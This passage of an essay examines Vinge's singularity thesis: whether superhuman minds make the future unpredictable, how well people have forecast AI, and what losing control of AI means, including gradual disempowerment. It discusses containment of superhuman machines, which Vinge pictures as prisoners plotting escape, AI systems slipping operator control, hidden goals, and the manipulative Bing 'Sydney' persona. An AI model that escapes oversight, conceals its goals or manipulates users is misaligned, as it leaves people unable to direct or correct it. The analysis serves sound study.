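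Kurzweil answered that adoption times were getting shorter, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the long-term trends. This reasonably answers the idea that a crisis or a cultural revolt would stop progress. It is weaker against More's example of computers in business, where the technology had stayed on its growth curve without the benefits keeping pace.

More and Kurzweil both expected the singularity around the middle of the century, Kurzweil in about 2045. More admitted that he had no formal model of how habits and organisations would slow progress, and said they might delay the transition by a couple of years or by twenty. He also thought they might stop slowing it if people eventually learned to understand and adjust their own minds and institutions. Kurzweil's equations would then have overstated the early progress and understated the final stage, when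 practice caught up with the technology already available.

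## Whether the future becomes unpredictable once machines outthink people

A forecaster can follow a steep curve as easily as a shallow one, as long as the curve keeps its shape. Vinge had a different reason for expecting prediction to fail, and it would apply even if machines overtook people slowly. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Minds more intelligent than people will come to drive events.
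2. To foresee what a mind will do, you must be at least as intelligent as it is.
3. So people cannot foresee what will happen once such minds drive events.

Vinge ran into this problem while writing fiction, before he wrote about it as a forecaster. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about raising intelligence by connecting a brain directly to a computer's data. The important sequel would have been about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces and which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can make a character richer or stronger than anyone alive just by saying so, but to give the character a plan that only a superhuman mind could devise, the author would have to devise it. Anyone who tries to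 forecast a future shaped by such minds faces the same obstacle, which Vinge later described as an "opaque wall" across the future.

In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More repeats an illustration that Vinge liked to use. If you brought Mark Twain to 1997, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". A guide could supply the information Twain lacked, but the goldfish could not use it. Vinge claimed that technical change had so far left people in Twain's position and that the singularity would put them in the goldfish's.

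The goldfish comparison holds only for some kinds of superhuman mind. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever reach a human insight. With a weakly superhuman mind, people would be like Twain with a guide who talks too fast. Given time, they could follow any one of its thoughts, but they would fall steadily further behind. Only a strongly superhuman mind would be as far beyond their understanding as ours is beyond a goldfish's.

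### Whether smarter minds would drive events

The first premise requires that superhuman minds both exist and control the things people want to predict. In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, the physicist Michael Nielsen used "Dominant AI" for a machine that takes over every area in which people care about being on top. He doubted that a superintelligence had to be one, and pointed out that Richard Feynman, for all his intelligence, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines dominance. If superintelligent machines settled in a niche that people hardly use, much of human life could go on as before and remain as predictable as it is now.

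Vinge, in his replies to the discussion, called the comparison with bacteria especially interesting. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible, though second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our neighbourhood.

The comparison is less reassuring from the bacteria's side because, although they flourish as a whole, people wipe out particular colonies every day for reasons no bacterium could anticipate. Smarter minds could likewise make human affairs unpredictable without wanting to rule them, if what they did for their own purposes had large effects on people. Nielsen's objection therefore narrows the premise to the areas such minds would affect. How much they would affect, and how soon, depends partly on the slow institutions that More thought a superintelligence would have to work through.

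### Whether people could understand a smarter mind

Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines could ever equal people, but the 1998 commentators mostly attacked his second premise. Hanson denied that minds fall on a single scale, each unable to understand those well above it. He thought the important division was between minds with general language, which can express and reason about a very wide range of claims, and minds without it. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot grasp abstract ideas about anything. People can grasp such ideas, and have already learned a good deal about the possible kinds of mind from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals. If describing future minds requires new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual",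 rather than ending abruptly.

Hanson also noticed that Vinge was making forecasts that his own thesis ruled out. The 1993 essay describes strongly superhuman minds in some detail. They would communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. Vinge thought traditional ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas assume separate, stable minds with only slow links between them. He used ordinary human concepts of mind to make these forecasts about life after the singularity.

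Damien Sullivan, another commentator, based a similar objection on the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan argued that people, or many of them, can act as universal computers. The difference between a superhuman mind and ours would then be like that between a newer computer and an older one with less memory, rather than that between a computer and a wristwatch. A broad-minded person could come to understand anything the superhuman mind did, "given time and data".

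However, that condition is decisive for prediction. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, uses 10^16 calculations per second as a conservative estimate of the computing needed to recreate the functions of a human brain. A person with a pencil who did one calculation per second would need about 320 million years to reproduce one second of such a machine's computation. The person would still be a universal computer, but would be too slow to predict what the machine would do. Sullivan himself did not deny the possibility of a "practical singularity" in which beings a thousand times faster than people overwhelmed them.

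Hanson and Sullivan make a good case that people could understand a superhuman mind's ideas once somebody explained them. But people might still be unable to predict what the mind will do, just as historians understand the causes of many wars that nobody foresaw.

A creature can also predict what it does not understand. Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians' list, used insects as an example. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it treats any large animal as a threat and flies away, and it is often right. Lice and cockroaches have thrived around people for as long as there have been houses. Their built-in picture of the world leaves out nearly everything about human life but still covers what matters to them. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

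But his examples are species, and a species can survive even when many of its members die. A simple model of a smarter creature is most reliable when that creature is not thinking about whoever relies on the model. A cockroach's instincts, for example, work well against a falling shoe but badly against poisoned bait, which a person designed with those instincts in mind.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Most of what happens in a human brain is already unconscious, and the conscious part works with the results. Vinge now imagined that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no bigger than a person's, but make decisions using an enormously better "intuition". We could imagine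 being such a creature, even though it would often surprise us.

Vinge settled on the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which ended most of this dispute. On 7 September 1998 Hanson told the list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked to use the word for some reason. Hanson then turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson thought Vinge had supported this only with an analogy to evolution.

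In *Vernor Vinge*, Brand summarises a later talk in which Vinge still thought a singularity the most likely outcome of the next few decades, and describes what lies beyond it as "unknowable". Vinge nevertheless never stopped speculating about it. He told Hanson that if the transition were slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

### Why a better chess player's moves are harder to predict than its victory

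Yudkowsky at first believed that the future after the singularity could not be predicted. In the 1998 discussion he argued that everything people take for granted rests on evolution, on the physics of everyday objects or on game theory among mortals, and that none of these would survive. His answer to the question of what life would be like after the singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He took a different view in a 2008 essay, which described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital, a reference site on AI for which he wrote extensively, develops this idea under the name "Vingean uncertainty".

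Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* starts from the most defensible form of Vinge's second premise. The article's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Anyone who writes a program that plays better than people therefore cannot, unaided, predict its exact moves.

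Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the same idea into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy limits this conclusion to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and grants that people could still do better than chance.

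The proof has gaps. Someone who is bad at chess can still predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, so Arbital adds the condition that the predictor works without a machine's help. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, the best play is common knowledge, so no intelligence can surprise a careful player by playing better. A beginner can also predict a grandmaster's move when the rules allow only one. These exceptions are narrow. In a complex game, nobody can reliably predict a much stronger player's moves by thought alone, and anyone who ran a copy of a dangerous machine to predict its behaviour would first have to make sure the copy could do no harm.

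The programmers of Deep Blue nevertheless knew that it would try to win its games and usually would. Arbital shows how this differs from knowing its moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If each turn had only one good move among twenty, the probability that RandomBlue would find all of them in a forty-move game would be about 10^−52.

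You also draw different conclusions when each player surprises you. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that you missed something and that your position is worse than you thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, you conclude that it picked a poor move by chance and that you will win sooner. Even an honest forecast of the moves leaves out some of what you know about the player. You also know that Deep Blue chooses moves for their results, which lets you predict the result better than the moves that lead to it.

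Vinge's inference therefore fails as it stands, because it may be easy to foresee where a superior mind will end up even when it is impossible to foresee each step. Yampolskiy's proof also does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", unless safety requires a forecast of every action. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggest that designers could instead inspect a system's design to predict the consequences of running it.

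The argument from chess is seriously limited because it assumes that we know what the players want. Suppose a spectator does not know whether a very strong player is trying to win or has secretly agreed to lose. The player's skill makes the intended result more likely, but it does not help the spectator predict who will win. The more skilled the player, the further off a forecast based on the wrong goal will be. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* similarly argues that as systems become more capable, their designers must predict their goals or actions more precisely to keep them safe. Yampolskiy adds that a real system's goals may be vague, such as "make the world better", and that most paths even to a desirable state have harmful side effects.

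Chess also restricts players to a fixed set of moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a beginner cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A mind acting in the wider world has no such fixed list of moves. It might use facts that people have not discovered, and they might not recognise its strategy as good even after seeing it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital contributors point out that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although their brains were the same, and ask why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

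### What physics and the makers' values would still determine

Nielsen thought the word "unknowable" set the wrong standard. Few events are certain in advance, and predicting usually means assigning different probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone could see that it was very likely. To show that the future after a singularity is unpredictable in this sense, Vinge would have to show that we should consider every possible future equally likely, an idea Nielsen found ridiculous.

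Nielsen suggested that predictions start with what cannot happen. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a machine able to send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no such machine will be built. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. They needed only facts available since the 1920s, so people may still find many limits on future technology in laws they already know. Computer science also sets limits. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, the task is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. No ordinary computer can solve this efficiently in general, however it is programmed. Vinge had once suggested that superhumans could reach any goal that a person could state and objectively measure, but he granted that Nielsen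 had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could reach.

Chaos sets another kind of limit on prediction. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow rapidly, as they do in the weather. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing among round disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so twelve collisions multiply it by about 244 million (5^12), enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no mind can predict its path beyond about twelve bounces. Better instruments help little, since making a measurement a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces to the forecast.

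A superintelligence would therefore predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than we do. This limits the advantage it would get from foresight, but it might not need much, because it could react to events as they happen, just as a pinball player can hit a ball without having predicted its path.

Limits like these exclude some futures but say little about the rest. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not so interesting, and was not sure how much anyone could say about politics or the economy, which people can hardly forecast even in the society they know. Bostrom was more ambitious. He expected that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. He then proposed what he called the track hypothesis, which has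 four steps:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what these minds value.
2. Minds with very advanced technology will be able to make the world conform to their values.
3. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears.
4. Each value has an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the value prizes. The world will probably settle into one of these states.

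A "track" is a course of events that, once begun, leads inevitably to one of these end states. On this view, a forecaster needs to ask which values will guide the first superintelligence, but does not need to follow any superhuman reasoning. Those values depend on people who live before machines outthink humans.

Bostrom mentioned two ways the future could still be obscure. We might know that pleasure is the dominant value but be unable to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it. Or we might know the arrangement but have no idea what it would be like to live in it. He thought that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this second sense as we are to goldfish, and that we could still predict a good deal about them.

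The third step is the weakest. Bostrom considered a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but set it aside because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He wrote that an unintended goal would require a serious mistake. But each way of making such a mistake adds another possible future, and nobody knows how many ways there are. Influential people also hold many values, which often conflict, and rarely want to maximise any of them. A forecaster using the hypothesis would need to know whether designers can reliably give a machine the values they intend, and whether those values stay fixed afterwards, as Bostrom assumed they would. The hypothesis narrows the future to a few possibilities only if both are true.

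His hypothesis also shows why the dispute matters. If nothing we do now had foreseeable effects after the singularity, trying to make it go well would be pointless.

### Why the horizon moves

Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge in 1998, defined a prediction as an observer's estimate of selected quantities for a certain time ahead. The claim that the future is unpredictable is therefore incomplete until one adds who is predicting what, and how far ahead. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon belongs to an observer and stays the same distance away as the observer moves. He thought the horizon had already arrived for most people, who had no model of the forces changing their society and would find a future full of smarter people and machines about as confusing as the present. But research organisations, he thought, might come to predict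 the whole system better than anyone before them.

In his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil, Max More distinguished two meanings of "horizon". Some people expect prediction to fail at a particular date, often around 2035. Others expect a moving horizon, which gets closer as change speeds up but also falls at a later and later date. He thought the moving horizon was probable. For example, suppose an observer can make useful predictions 30 years ahead in 2000 but only 15 years ahead in 2020. The horizon is then half as far away, but its date has moved from 2030 to 2035.

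If an observer at time t can see h years ahead, the horizon lies at the date t + h. This date moves later if h shrinks by less than one year per year, and earlier if h shrinks faster than that. The horizon is a fixed wall only if h shrinks by exactly one year every year until it reaches zero. Shrinking foresight is therefore not by itself evidence of a wall. Someone who expects a wall must show that foresight is shrinking by one year per year and will not level off at, say, six months.

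Kurzweil also expected the prediction horizon to move because people would merge with their technology, so that changes they could not follow today might be comprehensible when they happened. He added that someone would always be able to comprehend the changes under way, though that someone might be a superintelligence. This is probably too strong even for the present. Sullivan remarked on the Extropians' list that, by some accounts, no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Thousands of people understand it between them, and perhaps the members of a superhuman economy would likewise understand that economy only collectively.

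Kurzweil's definition of the singularity also depends on the observer. In a passage quoted by the blog Isegoria, he places it at the point where progress becomes so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". The same event would not be a singularity for an enhanced person who could keep up.

Kurzweil thought that even people without enhanced intelligence could predict something about the future beyond the Singularity, though poorly. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), he asks how brains capable of 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second could imagine what a civilisation capable of 10^60 will think and do in 2099. He answers that physicists have learned a good deal about the inside of black holes without ever entering one. In his 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he called it "difficult rather than impossible" to see past such a horizon. The comparison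 makes forecasting look better founded than it is, because physicists reason about black holes using equations they have tested elsewhere, and nobody has comparable equations for a civilisation.

### How well people have forecast AI

A forecast with a date and a probability can test these ideas better than an analogy can, at least for the years before any superintelligence. The simplest forecasts extend a trend, and some trends have lasted a long time. If we start from Thorstad's figure for the best chips of 1972 and apply Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, we get a forecast of 117 billion transistors for 2022. The actual number was 114 billion. The match is partly lucky, because a doubling time of 22 months would have made the forecast almost five times higher, but few forecasts stay so close over fifty years. Still, someone in 1972 who knew the exact number for 2022 could have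 learned very little from it about what people would do with the chips.

Vinge also forecast how machines would work. In 1998 he described two possibilities. Software might become so hard to manage that better hardware hardly improved it, and then there would be no singularity. Or the builders of very large systems might give up fully deterministic engineering for methods more like biology. He called the second a "powerful clue" that the singularity was coming, and guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. Engineers now train the leading AI systems as networks of artificial neurons instead of writing out their rules by hand, so he picked the right sign to watch for. This was one success among many guesses, and he introduced it as more than usually errant speculation.

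The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, has collected more systematic evidence. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that 169 people took part in from June to October 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear war, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, partly to find out whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

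Four of these questions were about what AI systems would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition-style problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
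| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters, who had the best general record, underestimated it most. The questions are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models raises all four scores, so the four errors are closer to a single large error about the pace of progress. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four results would occur.

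The same tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real amount was 0.01 million, so they were wrong by factors of 32 and 60. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, respectively, but it cost $7.50. Experts can be badly wrong about a technology two or three years ahead simply because they misjudge its speed, even when no superhuman intelligence is involved. This is enough to explain the AI errors as well, so those errors do not confirm that the future becomes harder to predict as machines approach human intelligence.

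Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result does not show that trend lines predict AI especially well. It does count against the idea that foresight in general had collapsed by 2025, since a collapse would have made the simple rules inaccurate too.

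The four AI questions covered only how well machines do on fixed lists of problems with known answers. Vinge's thesis concerns what happens when such machines choose the problems and act on the solutions, and no forecasting contest has yet scored predictions about that. The tournament also cannot show whose predictions about it to trust. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity, so neither optimists nor pessimists had a clearly better record over the three years. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030, and Vinge would have been surprised by a singularity after that year. One question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

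## What it means to lose control of technological change

Losing the ability to predict technological change is different from losing control of it, although Vinge expected superhuman machines to take away both together, and later writers often treat them as a single loss. People may be able to stop a technology they failed to forecast, and an accurate forecast does not guarantee that they can do anything about it. A singularity that ended prediction would therefore not necessarily end human control, and whether it did would depend on what "control" means.

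### Who controls what, and how

A claim about control is complete only if it specifies who has control, what they control and what they can do with it. Control may belong to a person, a company, a state or humanity as a whole. It may extend to one machine, an industry or the general course of technology. It may be the power to choose a direction, to correct errors along the way or to stop.

People often have some kinds of control without others. Nobody controls a traffic jam, even though each driver controls a car. A passenger who pulls the emergency brake can stop a train but cannot choose where it goes. Similarly, a company may have complete control of its AI system while the state has little control over the company and most citizens have little over either. Whether "we are losing control of AI" is true can therefore depend on who "we" refers to.

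Humanity is the oddest holder of control because it has no way of making decisions as a body. Cars and the internet spread through millions of separate choices, without anyone deciding on everyone's behalf that they should exist. People have still had a weaker kind of control. They could see what a technology did and then regulate it, repair the damage or refuse to buy it, because it changed slowly enough and needed people to run it. This is the best answer to a critic who fairly asks how people can lose control they never had. Losing control in this broad sense means becoming unable to direct, correct or stop the systems and processes that shape one's future.

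Definitions in AI policy are narrower. One of the most widely agreed covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives a lower threshold from a panel of forty independent experts, under which people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system.

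Suppose an AI system ignores its operators for a weekend and they shut it down on Monday. They lost control for two days by the panel's definition, but never lost it by the stricter one, because they regained it easily. Because the stricter definition uses the word "anyone", an AI system that obeyed a dictator perfectly would not count as a loss of control either, even if everybody else had lost all say over their lives.

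### Control without prediction, and prediction without control

| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can predict it** | A kettle coming to the boil | A solar eclipse |
| **People cannot predict it** | A chess program with an off switch | An earthquake |

Predicting something and controlling it are separate abilities, and people can have both, neither, or only one. Anyone can tell roughly when a kettle will boil and can turn it off first. Nobody can name the day of the next large earthquake or prevent it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the minute decades ahead but cannot delay it. The owner of a very strong chess program can unplug it in the middle of a game, even though he cannot foresee its moves.

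The chess owner keeps a narrow kind of control, since he can stop the program even though he cannot beat it. His off switch works unusually well because the program's moves affect nothing outside the game. When a program acts on the world, switching it off does not undo what it has done and may itself do harm. A hospital could shut down drug-ordering software that it no longer trusts, but it may keep using the software if patients would suffer during the shutdown.

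Prediction helps with control when people are slow to respond. To avoid a problem, they have to foresee it at least as far ahead as it takes them to act. Suppose legislators can foresee the effects of a new technology six months ahead but need two years to pass a law. If they start on a law as soon as they foresee a problem, it will take effect eighteen months after the problem arrives. They would do better with a power they could use within days, such as the authority to suspend a product. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather because it reacts quickly. So when the prediction horizon shrinks, people lose control only where they respond too slowly.

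### Small pushes and runaway processes

Transpolitica quotes Maxwell, who gives "a physical or moral watershed" as one example of a "singular point". At a watershed, a deviation too slight to notice determines which of two valleys people go down into.

Suppose a boulder rests on a ridge between two valleys, and surveyors know only that it lies within 10 millimetres of the crest. It is equally likely to roll east or west. If somebody moves it 1 millimetre to the east, the chance that it rolls east rises from 50 to 55 per cent, because the push changes the outcome for one-twentieth of its possible starting positions. Once the boulder has rolled ten metres down the western slope, anyone can predict which valley it will reach, and a push of 1 millimetre makes no difference. A push has the most influence at the crest, where prediction is worst, because the slope magnifies every small difference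 in position, including those caused by a deliberate push and by the surveyors' error.

Transpolitica infers that people must act before the singularity passes beyond their influence. That is partly right, but influence falls well short of control. Someone who moved the boulder 1 millimetre would still see it roll the wrong way 45 per cent of the time. To do better, they would need to know which valley they wanted and give the boulder a push that was large compared with the other forces on it.

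Vinge (1993) expected competition to bring on a runaway that nobody could control, but he thought people could influence how it began. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly revised version of his symposium essay, he wrote that "we are the initiators" and that people are free to choose initial conditions that make the result less hostile to them. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, since small things set off even the largest one, and admitted that the right nudge may not be obvious in either case.

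Vinge was pessimistic about keeping control once superhuman machines existed. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine that they were the prisoners, locked at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner could plan for ten years while about five minutes passed outside. Vinge also doubted that designers could build rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

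Vinge's argument from competition describes a situation like the traffic jam. Each government can stop its own programme but not the others, and each fears that if it stops alone, someone else will gain the advantage. But this argument fits badly with his view that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. A government that believed him would have good reason to stop just short of building one, since it could not use the machine as a tool. The race would continue to the end only if every earlier step brought a real advantage and nobody could tell which step was the last. Both conditions are plausible, but neither makes the singularity inevitable.

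*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) draws on the historian Alex Roland, who denies that the development of military technology is inevitable. In Roland's metaphor, technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it.

Vinge's reasoning also limits the freedom he left people to choose the initial conditions. If competition eliminates safe machines that perform worse, people can choose only conditions that put them at little disadvantage. A rule that bound every competitor would give them more choice, because it would disadvantage none of them relative to the others, but Vinge assumed that no such rule would hold. People's control over the start of a singularity therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can make agreements and check that everyone keeps them.

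### How people could lose influence without a singularity

In Vinge's account, people abruptly lose control to minds that outthink them. Other writers expect a slower process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers a gradual loss more likely than an instantaneous one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

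*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose control without a critical event. Machines become better or cheaper than people at nearly every kind of work, including making decisions and keeping others company, without ever leaping ahead in ability or conspiring to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, think, fight and obey, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. If machines replace people in these roles, the systems will no longer depend on people,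 and people will lose most of their bargaining power.

In the economy, the process would run as follows:

1. Companies hand work and then decisions to AI systems, which they can copy at will and run day and night. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower than their rivals and lose business.
2. People expect machines to take over more kinds of work, so they invest less in learning to do it themselves, which makes the replacement easier.
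3. Wages shrink as a share of income. In the United States they have made up about 60 per cent of economic output for more than a century.
4. Consumers have less of the total to spend, so their wishes guide less of what companies produce. Their spending now equals about 70 per cent of American output.

Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.

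People might remain well off for a long time, through investments or state payments, while their influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold, the population stays the same, and the share of income that goes to people falls from 100 to 5 per cent. People are then five times as rich as before, but they direct only a twentieth of the economy. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could still occur at that income. If AI-run businesses bid up the price of land twentyfold, people could afford only a quarter as much land as before. The same could happen with energy and raw materials.

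The argument about culture treats ideas and customs as spreading from person to person and competing for attention. In the past, harmful ideas also spread, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an idea spreading regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

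States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to the "rentier states" funded by oil. Such states do not need their citizens to be productive, so they can ignore what their citizens want. Automated police and armies would remove another check on the state, since human soldiers sometimes refuse orders and a government has to avoid antagonising their families. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

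Using one of these systems to correct another can leave people with less control. If wages collapse, for instance, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens whose taxes once funded the state would then depend on its payments, which would give it economic leverage over them even as it needed them less and less. Meanwhile, the companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to influence public opinion and policy.

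Every AI system in this scenario could keep obeying its owner. Any company could switch off its machines, but it would lose to competitors that kept theirs running. People would have lost control of society while still controlling each machine, so the stricter definition of loss of control would not cover their situation. They might also have predicted the outcome. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can foresee gradual disempowerment and still be unable to prevent it, as with the eclipse.

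### Whether people would let it happen

An obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. Drawing on sociology and history, Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and leave out feedback that would slow the process down. They therefore depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect to happen. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail, for example, can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements, bans or conflict long before machines could do everyone's work. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity.

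Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to fail, because pressure in one system spreads to the others and those who hold out fall behind. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that events would unfold as smoothly as they describe. But he does not show that people would keep their influence after the conflict, and he includes "lock-in" among the mechanisms, so a society could also become stuck with a bad result. Timing matters too, because a strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers. If wages rise before they collapse, people may feel little need to strike while it could still work.

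Another objection is that some people would keep control. Machines do not own themselves, so the income that workers lose would go to shareholders, who are people. On this view, a few people would gain power over the rest, which is alarming but familiar, and humanity as a whole would have lost nothing to machines. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners would also hand over their decisions, because the work would be too fast, large and complex for them to oversee, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. This part of their case needs more support than they give it. An owner whose machines do what he wants has a good deal of control even if he cannot follow each decision, as a shareholder may have over a company he does not understand. The argument better supports the claim that most people could lose influence than the claim that everyone could.

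The scenario also assumes that machines will replace people almost completely. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may compete with people in nearly all mental work, including any new tasks it creates. If people remain necessary for even a modest part of production, government or defence, they keep some of the leverage they would lose in the scenario.

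In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticize research on uncontrollable AI more broadly. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims with little support, loose comparisons between machines and human minds, and scant attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to study how society adopts AI instead of worst-case scenarios. They searched for papers in September 2024, four months before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, and much of that paper concerns the institutions they found neglected. Their criticism about evidence still applies to it, because nobody has observed the full chain of plausible steps it describes. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems or the share of popular culture they produce. A steady rise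 in these figures alongside falling public influence would support the argument.

### How much control people had over AI in 2026

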